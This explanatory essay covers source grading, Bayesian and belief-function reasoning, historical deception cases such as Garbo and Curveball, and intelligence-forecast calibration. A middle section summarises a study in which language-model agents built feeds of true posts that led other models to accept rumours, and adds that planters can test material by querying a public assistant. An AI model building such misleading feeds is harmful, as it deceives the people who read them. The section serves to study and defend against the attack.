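A reader who wants more evidence might also go back to the same source. If the regional site investigated afresh and reported the stoppage again, the probability would rise to 0.85, compared with 0.94 for a report from a new site. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second report from the same source raises the probability more than one from a new source when (1 − r)(1 − a) exceeds one half. This happens with a doubtful source that would rarely make the claim at random, because hearing it twice is good evidence that the source isn't guessing. They also find that a second favourable result from the same instrument, on a different test of a hypothesis, can make the hypothesis less likely, because an instrument that gives positive results whatever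 it tests starts to look like a randomiser.

These results depend on the assumption that an unreliable source makes a new, independent guess in each report. Claveau identifies this as a limitation of the model in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. A news site that misread a maintenance stop on Monday will probably misread it again on Tuesday, so its second report would add much less evidence than the model implies.

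### What "grade them independently" can mean

NATO's instruction is consistent with Bayes' rule if it is read as a rule about recording evidence. Bayes' rule takes separate inputs for the source and the claim and combines them once.

The grades can't be statistically independent, though, because good sources send more true reports. Ten of Samet's captains treated the letter and number as unrelated, which Icard calls counterintuitive even by the doctrine's own definitions. The plausibility of a particular report also affects how far the reader should trust its source.

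A source's reliability and the truth of its claim are sometimes connected even before the source reports. Bovens and Hartmann assume independence only where the reasons for trusting an instrument have nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the regional site gets its factory news from the plant's press officer, who loses their job if the plant closes. The site would be well informed while the factory is running and badly informed once it has stopped, so one reliability figure could not describe it in both cases.

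Any change to the source's letter grade should be provisional until the facts are known. In the example with a prior of 0.01, the report lowers trust in the site from 0.70 to 0.065. If the factory did stop, trust should rise to 0.875, above its starting value. A permanent downgrade for the surprising story would then have penalised the site for being the first to report a true event.

### Keeping ignorance apart from doubt

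Bayes' rule requires a prior and two error rates, but a grade of F6 means the evaluator has no basis for any of them. Entering 50% would hide this lack of evidence, because 50% can also be the probability of heads for a coin that thousands of tosses have shown to be fair.

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, keeps these cases apart. It spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, including the set "stopped or running", which represents not knowing. Shafer's discounting operation, as *Multidimensional Approach to Reliability Evaluation of Information Sources* describes it, applies to a source that is reliable to a degree α:

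weight on "stopped" = α

weight on "stopped or running" = 1 − α

If α is 0.7, the report gives a weight of 0.7 to "stopped" and 0.3 to "stopped or running". It gives no weight to "running" alone, because doubt about the source is not evidence that the factory is running.

Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, obtain the same weights for a source that tells the truth when reliable and behaves in some unknown way otherwise. They describe each claim with two figures, support (the weight in its favour) and possibility (1 minus the weight against it). The gap between them measures ignorance.

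| What the reader knows | Support for "stopped" | Possibility of "stopped" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (F6) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An established 50% chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One report, with α = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

The gap disappears if the reader has an exact prior. With a prior of 0.2 and an α of 0.7, Haenni and Hartmann's formula gives 0.45 for both support and possibility. This is lower than the 0.67 from Bayes' rule because not knowing how the source fails has the same effect here as assuming it always reports a stoppage when it is unreliable.

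Audun Jøsang's subjective logic records similar information as an opinion, which has three parts (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) that add up to 1, plus a base rate to fall back on. An opinion can describe a source's record as well as a claim. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a formula in an AI system that gives a source with no past reports an uncertainty of 1. A source with 50 right and 50 wrong gets belief and disbelief of 0.49 each and an uncertainty of 0.02. The first source should be graded F because it has no record, while the second source's record justifies a poor grade.

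An opinion also yields a single probability, which is belief plus the base rate multiplied by uncertainty. An F6 report about the struggling factory therefore gives 0.2, the base rate, and not 0.5. For a discounted report, the answer depends on when the reader measured trust in the source:

| Base rate | Trust before reading the claim | Resulting probability | Trust after reading the claim | Resulting probability |
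|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.065 | 0.075 |

Using the revised trust gives exactly the same answers as Bayes' rule. Using the old trust makes little difference for a fairly plausible claim, but makes the probability of the surprising one more than nine times too high. A letter grade based only on a source's record is therefore a poor guide to how much to discount surprising news.

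Researchers have used subjective logic to model the Admiralty grades, treating both the letter and the number as opinions. Icard objects that people would disagree about the numerical values of these opinions just as they disagree about the labels. That is a fair criticism of any method that requires evaluators to supply numbers, including Bayes' rule.

### When sources contradict each other

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their weights. Some products come from contradictory pairs, such as "stopped" from one source and "running" from the other. The rule adds these up as the conflict, K, discards them, and divides the rest by 1 − K so that the total is 1 again.

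Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can fail badly when sources conflict. In the case set out in *Zadeh Example*, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues from a similar example that the rule cannot manage conflict between sources at all.

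Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault is in how Zadeh modelled the doctors. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, ruling it out. If both are infallible, the tumour is the only diagnosis left, and Bayes' rule would give the same result from the same zeros. Discounting each doctor by only one per cent (α = 0.99) removes the absurdity, giving meningitis and concussion support of 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015.

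The reply is convincing for Zadeh's example, but the rule doesn't suit every conflict. Suppose one site reports that the factory has stopped, another reports that it is running, and α is 0.7 for both. The conflict, K, is 0.49. Dempster's rule discards it and gives each claim support of 0.41, leaving 0.18 as ignorance. Ronald Yager's alternative moves the conflict into ignorance, giving each claim 0.21 and leaving 0.58 undecided. Hossain and colleagues prefer this kind of approach because dividing by 1 − K can produce overconfident results. But it makes a strong disagreement between two good sources look more like an F6, so a reader would need to see K as well.

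Both approaches can mistake a copied report for independent evidence. Under Dempster's rule, two reports with α at 0.7 give a combined support of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, but if one is a copy, the support should stay at 0.7. Haenni and Hartmann assume independent sources and leave dependence for later work. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* extends Dempster's rule to dependent sources, but the evaluator still has to find out how the sources depend on each other.

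## What can a deceiver do to the two grades?

The calculations so far assumed that the regional news site makes only honest mistakes. Suppose instead that a short seller, who profits if the owner's shares fall, wants readers to believe that the factory has stopped. The short seller can manipulate the letter grade by letting a site build up a good record and then using that site to lie, or manipulate the number by running the story on several sites that look independent. Either way, the evaluator can follow the instructions and still give the grade the short seller wanted.

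### Earning an A and spending it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models the attack on the letter as a game. A receiver makes a series of decisions using reports from a sender, without knowing whether the sender is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants and always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can make any promise that a friend can, so only a record of accurate and useful reports makes a sender credible. The enemy therefore has a reason to build such a record too and "cash in" on it later.

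A simplified version shows when the enemy should wait before lying. Suppose the receiver acts on every report until one proves false, then ignores the sender for good. On a matter worth 1, the enemy loses 1 by sending a true report, because it helps the receiver, and gains 1 by sending a false one. Lying immediately gains 1, while telling the truth on four such matters and then lying about one worth 10 gains −4 + 10 = 6. In general, waiting through n true reports on matters worth 1 is better only if the lie is worth more than n + 1. The source's record is therefore a poor guide to the reports that matter most.

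In fuller versions of the game, the receiver expects this. As a result, the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it, as Morris (2001) describes in *Political Correctness*. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque gave the sender imperfect information, so honest senders also make mistakes and a single false report no longer proves that the sender is an enemy.

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested whether people guard against the attack. Each receiver played 20 rounds with the same sender, who knew the truth and reported on it. In each round, the receiver stated a belief, then learned whether the sender had lied. Round five counted for more than the others. In the basic version, 20% of senders always told the truth, and the rest were malevolent, meaning they wanted the receiver to be wrong. About 28% of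 the malevolent senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, which paid better than the other strategies people tried. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution in round five.

On those figures, a sender with four true reports was about as likely to be one of these deceivers (0.8 × 0.28 = 0.22) as to be honest (0.20). But a receiver who assumed that malevolent senders lie at random half the time would calculate the chance of honesty as 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴) = 0.80. Ettinger and Jehiel explain their results similarly, with three-quarters of participants reasoning coarsely about how senders behave. A letter grade can lead an evaluator into the same error because it summarises a whole record without showing which reports had anything at stake.

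A good grade may even attract an attack. Grant (2021), in *Trusting a Double Agent*, models an agent who deals with two rival services. In this model, the more one service trusts the agent, the more inclined the agent is to work against it. The agent can gain an advantage only at the expense of a service that trusts them.

### The factory numbers with a hidden controller

Let q be the probability that a deceiver controls the regional site and has kept it honest until this story. A controlled site reports a stoppage only if there isn't one. Otherwise the earlier error rates apply, so the likelihood ratio of the report is

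(1 − q) × 0.8 / ((1 − q) × 0.1 + q)

With the same 20% prior and no chance of control, the probability of a stoppage after the report was 0.67. If q is 0.05, the likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 5.2 and the probability to 0.57. If q is 0.2, they drop to 2.3 and 0.36, so the story is more likely false than true. A short seller who would run the story whether or not it was true lowers the probability slightly less, to 0.58 and 0.43 for the same two values of q.

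A clean record doesn't lower q, because a patient deceiver produces one too, and it can even raise q. Suppose an honest site gets 90% of its stories right, while a deceiver who knows the facts gets every story right until the last. After 20 correct stories, a q of 0.05 should rise to 0.30, since an honest site would manage such a run only 12% of the time. The next report of a stoppage would then leave the probability at 0.27. This example overstates the case against a perfect record, because some honest sites are very careful, and a clever deceiver would include a few mistakes anyway. Still, "a history of complete reliability", which the code requires for an A, is weak evidence against control.

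Suppose a second site reports the stoppage, and there is a 5% chance that one deceiver controls both sites. If nobody does, the sites are independent. The likelihood ratio is (0.95 × 0.8²) / (0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05) = 10.2, and the probability that the stoppage happened is 0.72, compared with 0.94 without the chance of a shared controller. The table extends this to larger groups in which every site reports the stoppage.

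| Sites that all report a stoppage | Probability if certainly independent | Probability with a 5% chance of one controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Over 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.34 |

The likelihood ratio can never exceed (1 − q)/q, which is 19 here, however many sites agree. Even if honest sites never missed or invented a stoppage, the probability could not rise above 0.83. With these sites, it starts to fall after the second report. Each honest site misses a real stoppage one time in five, so it is suspicious when all ten report one. A reader who doesn't know how many sites stayed silent can't draw that conclusion, but the limit of 19 still applies.

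Ruling out a common controller can therefore help more than finding another source. A third site would lower the probability from 0.72 to 0.70. Checking who owns the first two would raise it to 0.89 by cutting q from 0.05 to 0.01.

### Britain's double agents

During the Second World War, the British security service, MI5, caught German agents in Britain and persuaded many of them to change sides. J. C. Masterman chaired the Twenty Committee, which oversaw the mix of true and false information these agents sent back. His official account, *The Double-Cross System*, written in 1945 and published in 1972, concludes that the British had in effect been running Germany's spy network in Britain.

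The most famous of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo. He volunteered to spy for Germany to deceive it, and invented 27 sub-agents to supply his reports. He and his case officer gained the Germans' trust with true information that did little harm. In 1942 he sent a letter warning of the Allied landings in North Africa. It was postmarked before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late to be useful. His German handlers regretted the delay and praised the report. In the simplified game, each true report harms the deceiver, but this one did the British almost no harm and still improved Garbo's record as much as a useful warning would have.

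In June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings began, Garbo reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Other double agents supported the story, and fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft suggested that a large army group was waiting in south-east England. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Garbo, because German commanders already expected an attack there.

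Both Admiralty Code grades failed. Garbo's letter grade for reliability reflected a record that MI5 had written for him. The number grade for credibility failed more completely, because agents' reports, intercepted signals and sightings of landing craft all seemed to confirm one another, but the same deception planners had arranged them all. British codebreakers were also reading German intelligence messages, so the planners could see which stories the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. Anyone planting material for a public AI assistant can get similar feedback by asking it questions.

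Axelrod (1979) models when to use a resource like this. Exploiting a means of surprise usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for when the stakes are higher. Masterman's committee was prepared to lose its whole network in one great deception before the invasion. Axelrod also suggests that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

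The British network survived its great lie, which Sobel's theory would not lead us to expect. In such models, according to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the sender usually builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. But the trust is destroyed only if the receiver discovers the lie. The Germans could see that no attack on Calais had come, but they couldn't tell whether the Allies had planned one and changed their minds. Germany awarded Garbo the Iron Cross that summer. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, show that in their model a double agent's position must eventually collapse, partly because both agencies keep learning, but this is little help to an agency that discovers the deception after the decisive battle.

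### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and made up a story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US WMD Commission examined his case in its 2005 report. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about 100 reports from him in 2000 and 2001. In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on Curveball when they judged that Iraq had such laboratories.

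The letter grade failed first, because nobody on the American side had properly established one. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not vet Curveball, and the Germans would not let the Americans question him freely. According to the commission, analysts believed him largely because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already thought. In effect, they inferred the letter from the number. The commission's account suggests nearly the opposite of the explanation in *From Unreliable Sources*, which blames the error on analysts who trusted their sources without considering plausibility. Bovens and Hartmann's model shows that a plausible claim justifies somewhat more trust in its source, but the increase should be much smaller if the source may be choosing claims for their plausibility. Curveball should have been graded F until somebody had checked his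 background.

The number then failed as well, because a few other sources seemed to support him. One was a defector with links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that this defector was a fabricator, but his claims still appeared in the October estimate.

The commission found no evidence that the exile group had influenced Curveball. Two fabricators can agree without ever meeting if both know what their listeners expect to hear. Tracing each report to its origin would not necessarily expose them, because the reports come from different people, but their shared incentive still makes the reports dependent.

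### Misleading with true posts

A deceiver can mislead without lying. In an experiment on conflicts of interest, *Deceptive Communication* found that senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth. Someone attacking the factory could collect posts about cancelled overtime, a furnace under repair and a half-empty car park. All three could be true of a working factory, but together they suggest a closure.

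Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this method on language models. They used Twitter posts about six real events and 1,090 rumours about those events that annotators had labelled false or unverified. Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini built a feed for each rumour. One selected true material and drafted a narrative that made the rumour plausible, another split the narrative into short posts and ordered them, and the third checked the facts and asked for revisions. The copies could not present the rumour as an established fact or use any source post that stated it.

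The researchers gave the model under test the feed without the rumour and asked it to identify the main claim and rate its confidence in that answer. They then revealed the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. They repeated this five times for each rumour with each of 14 models: five from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, three Claude Haiku models, and six small open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

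On average, the proprietary models accepted 74.4% of the rumours and the open-weight models 70.3%. The table gives the averages for each event. The "high confidence" columns count only the runs in which the model accepted the rumour after giving its first report a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Event | Proprietary: accepted | Proprietary: accepted, high confidence | Open-weight: accepted | Open-weight: accepted, high confidence |
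|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo attack | 78.0% | 60.1% | 69.3% | 58.9% |
| Sydney siege | 78.8% | 55.7% | 80.4% | 65.2% |
| Ferguson protests | 68.3% | 46.2% | 64.6% | 54.0% |
| Ottawa shooting | 81.4% | 61.2% | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| Germanwings crash | 64.7% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| Putin's disappearance from view | 51.8% | 23.6% | 54.5% | 33.6% |

In one Charlie Hebdo example, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although nothing in the feed established the order of the deaths. The arrangement of the posts mattered a great deal. The full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance for the Charlie Hebdo rumours, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt handled the whole task.

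The models stated their confidence before they saw the rumour, so the high-confidence figures show that models that were sure of their reading often went on to accept the rumour, not that they were 80% sure of the rumour itself. Some of the unverified rumours may also have been true, as was the one that the Ottawa gunman had converted to Islam. The experiment therefore measures how often models accept conclusions that the evidence doesn't establish, which is not quite the same as how often they believe something false.

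Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model tested, accepted the fewest rumours (42.4%), while Claude 3 Haiku accepted 91.5%. None of the models dates from 2026, and stronger current models may do better still. When Hu and colleagues asked two small models to reason step by step, acceptance rose by three percentage points in one and seven in the other.

Consulting more readers did not solve the problem either. Acceptance across the groups of models was between 59.6% and 75.0% when the researchers took a majority vote of five runs, and between 57.7% and 69.5% when another model reviewed the feed and all five reports. All five runs read the same feed, so their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

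Grading each post would not have stopped this attack, since an evaluator could correctly give every post a 1 or a 2. The error is in the conclusion, which the reader infers and nobody grades. NATO doctrine, as Icard quotes it, does require reports to keep fact and interpretation clearly apart. An assistant could follow that rule by marking which parts of an answer its sources state and which it inferred.

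Hu and colleagues built a monitor that does something similar. It checks whether any single post would establish the claim if accurate, and warns if the feed strongly promotes a claim that no post establishes. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of ordinary feeds in date order. But when the researchers used the same procedure to build feeds around true claims, the monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of them, so it would often miss a sound conclusion that depends on combining several posts.

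Adding the warning and an option to answer "uncertain" improved the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The models did best when fictional names replaced the real ones, scoring between 68.3% and 76.8%. But that is only 1.9 to 10.4 points better than a model that always answered "uncertain", which would have scored 66.4% because 158 of the 238 test claims were rumours.

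### What tradecraft adds

Intelligence officers also ask questions that neither grade fully covers, such as whether the source had access to what they report. Curveball had lost his job in 1995, just when he said he had started work on the mobile laboratories, so checking his employment would have raised serious doubts. But checking access doesn't protect against someone like Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union and had excellent access.

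Knowing a source's motive helps to show which of its reports to doubt. Morris's model includes an adviser who may be biased towards one answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a stoppage at the factory, and an honest adviser's information is right 90% of the time. There is also a 20% chance that the adviser is a short seller who always reports a stoppage. If the adviser reports that the factory is running, that is 90% likely to be true, because only an honest adviser would say so. A report of a stoppage is only 77% likely to be true, and a single reliability letter for the adviser would not show this difference.

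Morris identifies a drawback of acting on motive. Honest advisers who want people to listen to them in future may avoid saying anything a biased adviser would say. If they care enough about their reputation, they convey no useful information. An evaluator who marked down every site that reported bad news about a listed company might therefore discourage honest sites from reporting a real closure.

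Another precaution is to limit how much depends on an untested source. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related game in which the person receiving advice has the hidden bias. When the possible bias is large, it is best to start with small decisions and move on to larger ones, because the prospect of future advice keeps the biased person behaving well. Starting small limits early losses, but the incentive to behave well disappears when no larger decisions remain.

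It may be most useful to ask who controls the channel. The limit of 19 applies only to sources that the same deceiver might control. Suppose a customer drives past the factory and sees no lorries, and that this is four times as likely if the factory has stopped as if it is running. If the deceiver can't arrange that observation, it raises the probability that the factory has stopped from 0.72 after two sites to 0.91. No number of further sites could raise it that far. Physical observations can also be faked, as the dummy landing craft showed, and Axelrod argues that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception.

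Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method devised by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer, combines such checks. The analyst lists the possible explanations, including deception, and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. The analyst looks for evidence against an explanation, because evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help to choose between them.

| Evidence | The factory has stopped | The site made a mistake | Somebody planted the story |
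|---|---|---|---|
| The regional site reports a stoppage | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Two other sites repeat the report | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The regional site has a clean record | Fits | Fits less well | Fits |
| Loaded lorries are still leaving | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

The lorries count against a stoppage. The site's clean record counts slightly against an honest mistake, but careful sites make mistakes too, so the record is not enough to show that somebody planted the story. To show that, the analyst would need to look at who owns the site or who gave it the story.

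The experimental support for this method is weak. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just trained in it with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The task was a probability problem with no deceiver, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps against planted evidence.

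Considering the possibility of deception can also lead analysts to defend a deceptive source. Curveball falsely claimed that mobile laboratories drove in and out of one site at a spot where satellite images showed a wall. Analysts explained this away by suggesting that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

The evidence for checking access, motive and control still comes largely from histories such as those of Garbo and Curveball, in which we already know who was lying. In a fair test, evaluators would receive a mix of honest and planted reports without knowing which were which. The test would also have to count how many honest sources they rejected, because evaluators could catch every deceiver by suspecting everyone.

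## How well calibrated are intelligence analysts?

Garbo and Curveball are famous because they fooled people, so their cases are weak evidence of how often analysts are right in ordinary work. Measuring that requires collecting many probability judgments and checking them against events. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence does not do this systematically. The most detailed evidence comes from one office in Canada, where the analysts did very well.

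### The Canadian forecasts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In the internal versions of their reports, they gave most forecasts a probability out of ten. For example, they rated it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. The finished reports left the numbers out. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether each event had happened.

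The analysts were on the right side of even in 94% of cases, meaning they gave more than 50% to events that happened and 50% or less to events that didn't. The AUROC was 0.940 and the Brier score 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split the Brier score into parts that measure discrimination and calibration separately:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration index

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

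The variance, 0.240, is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall share of events that happened. The analysts' ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't reduced this score by 0.182, or 76%. The calibration index is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened, so 0 is perfect. Its square root gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points. This root is a slightly harsher measure than the ECE because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

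Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were on average 7.6 points too close to 50%, so events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast, and unlikely ones less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy, whereas people are normally overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Still, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply avoiding firm judgments.

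### Correcting for caution

If an office is consistently too cautious, somebody can adjust its numbers afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that turns a forecast f into a more extreme one, t:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a, and they found that a = 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11.2, or a probability of 92%. The office's scale didn't include 92%, so they rounded each result to the nearest value on the scale.

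| Original forecast (out of 10) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remapped forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The formula cut the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2, and the rounded version cut it to 4.6. Overall accuracy would improve less. Even if the remapping did not reduce discrimination, the Brier score would fall only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because most of the remaining error comes from not knowing which events will happen.

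They also chose the value of a using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. The table also turns every 90% into a certainty. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can change a probability of 1, so a reader who then learned that an important source was under enemy control could not lower it. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts, and add that readers who already allow for an office's caution might correct for it twice.

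### The forecasts that nobody could score

The 1,514 forecasts are about 65% of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the reports. About 16% of the 2,315 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert to numbers. About 20% of the rest had unclear outcomes, usually because the forecast was imprecise.

Mandel and Barnes tested whether leaving out the unclear outcomes and vague forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly or half true raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the first test is lenient because when an outcome counts as 0.5, even a completely certain forecast adds only 0.25 to the total. A confident mistake would normally add up to 1.

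Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 1,609 (44%) were too vague to score. The others expressed probability in words, which the researchers converted to numbers. The analysts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, and were again underconfident. The researchers also tested whether the analysts had done well by choosing easy topics. The analysts' main judgments were as accurate as the rest, and the forecasts they were almost sure of, which should have been the easiest, showed worse discrimination than the others. Easy topics are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

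Scoring methods cannot count forecasts that analysts never made. Riehle describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee examined 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. Only three had proved incorrect, but the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South.

### Why other studies find overconfidence

The Canadian analysts did much better than earlier research had suggested they would. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, as Mandel and Barnes summarise it, the best forecasters' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and experience didn't help them, whereas senior Canadian analysts had better discrimination than junior ones. But the two groups answered different questions, so differences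 in skill may not account for the whole gap.

Tetlock and others ran a large forecasting tournament in which researchers scored volunteers' probability estimates for world events. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers two years of it, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The same people tended to keep doing well, so their success was not mainly luck. Accuracy was correlated with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and with training in probability and working in teams. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, training and teamwork were tested in controlled experiments, so the evidence that they improve accuracy is stronger than the evidence for personal traits. The volunteers were still moderately overconfident as a group. Events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

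That last figure comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which found much worse overconfidence among national security officials. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" to everything.

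The officials answered quickly and alone, on topics they might know little about. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, and managers and colleagues reviewed their work. That could explain much of the difference, but review doesn't guarantee caution. The survey article cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. Those judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

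Calibration also depends on the type of question, so calling someone well or badly calibrated means little without specifying the task. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, asked 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of large cities. The analysts were overconfident when asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the answer, but underconfident on true-or-false questions.

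### Did a prediction market beat the reports?

A prediction market lets people trade shares in whether an event will happen, and the price serves as the group's probability. US agencies ran one for analysts on a classified network. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with those in finished intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five other analysts estimated the probability that each report implied. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 11.4 percentage points on average, and Stastny and Lehner concluded that crowds generally forecast better than experts.

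Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the original article's data. The five readers had also given their own forecasts, which the original article had not compared with the prediction market's.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
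| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| What readers thought it implied, given later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the five readers were about as accurate as the market, so it is hard to attribute the market's accuracy to the wisdom of crowds. The readers appeared to do even better after reading the reports, but that difference could be chance, and later news may explain some of it.

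Mandel also argues that the readers' own opinions influenced what they thought the reports implied, because the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.52. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two sensible forecasts of the same events should be correlated even if the reader interprets the report faithfully. Stastny and Lehner had compared readers of the same report and found that 61% of the estimates leaned towards the reader's own view, when chance would give 50%, which suggests a small influence.

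The bigger problem is that the readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers. If one reader takes a report to mean 20% and another 70%, nobody can say how accurate it was. Many of the reports were therefore too unclear for the comparison to show that the market was better.

Even if the market clearly outperformed the analysts, there would be several possible explanations. Traders choose their questions and when to answer them, and they find out whether they were right. They are also volunteers, who may be better than average at forecasting. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using approved probability words and others using numbers.

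### Standards, numbers, feedback or selection?

There is little evidence that written standards produce good calibration. Riehle reports that US reviewers grade reports against every standard in Directive 203 except accuracy, because it is so difficult to judge. They have occasionally checked accuracy on request. In a 2016 review, 87% of the wider intelligence community's judgments about the future proved accurate, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. That office works under the same directive as the rest of the community, so the directive alone can't ensure accuracy.

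Numeric probabilities don't seem to explain the Canadian results either. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers. They still recommend numbers, because accuracy suffers when readers interpret verbal probabilities for themselves. Numbers also make forecasts much easier to score.

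There is better evidence that feedback improves calibration. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) observes that well-calibrated experts, such as weather forecasters and bridge players, receive plenty of good feedback. In the 2025 survey, some officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That was a real improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better by answering "50%" every time.

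However, 91% of that improvement came from officials becoming more cautious. Kelly and Mandel found a similar shift toward caution after a training course of three to four hours. It improved the analysts' ranges, where they had been overconfident, but made them even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Such training would probably have made the Canadian forecasts worse, because they were already too cautious, so an office needs to measure its own bias before it tries to correct it.

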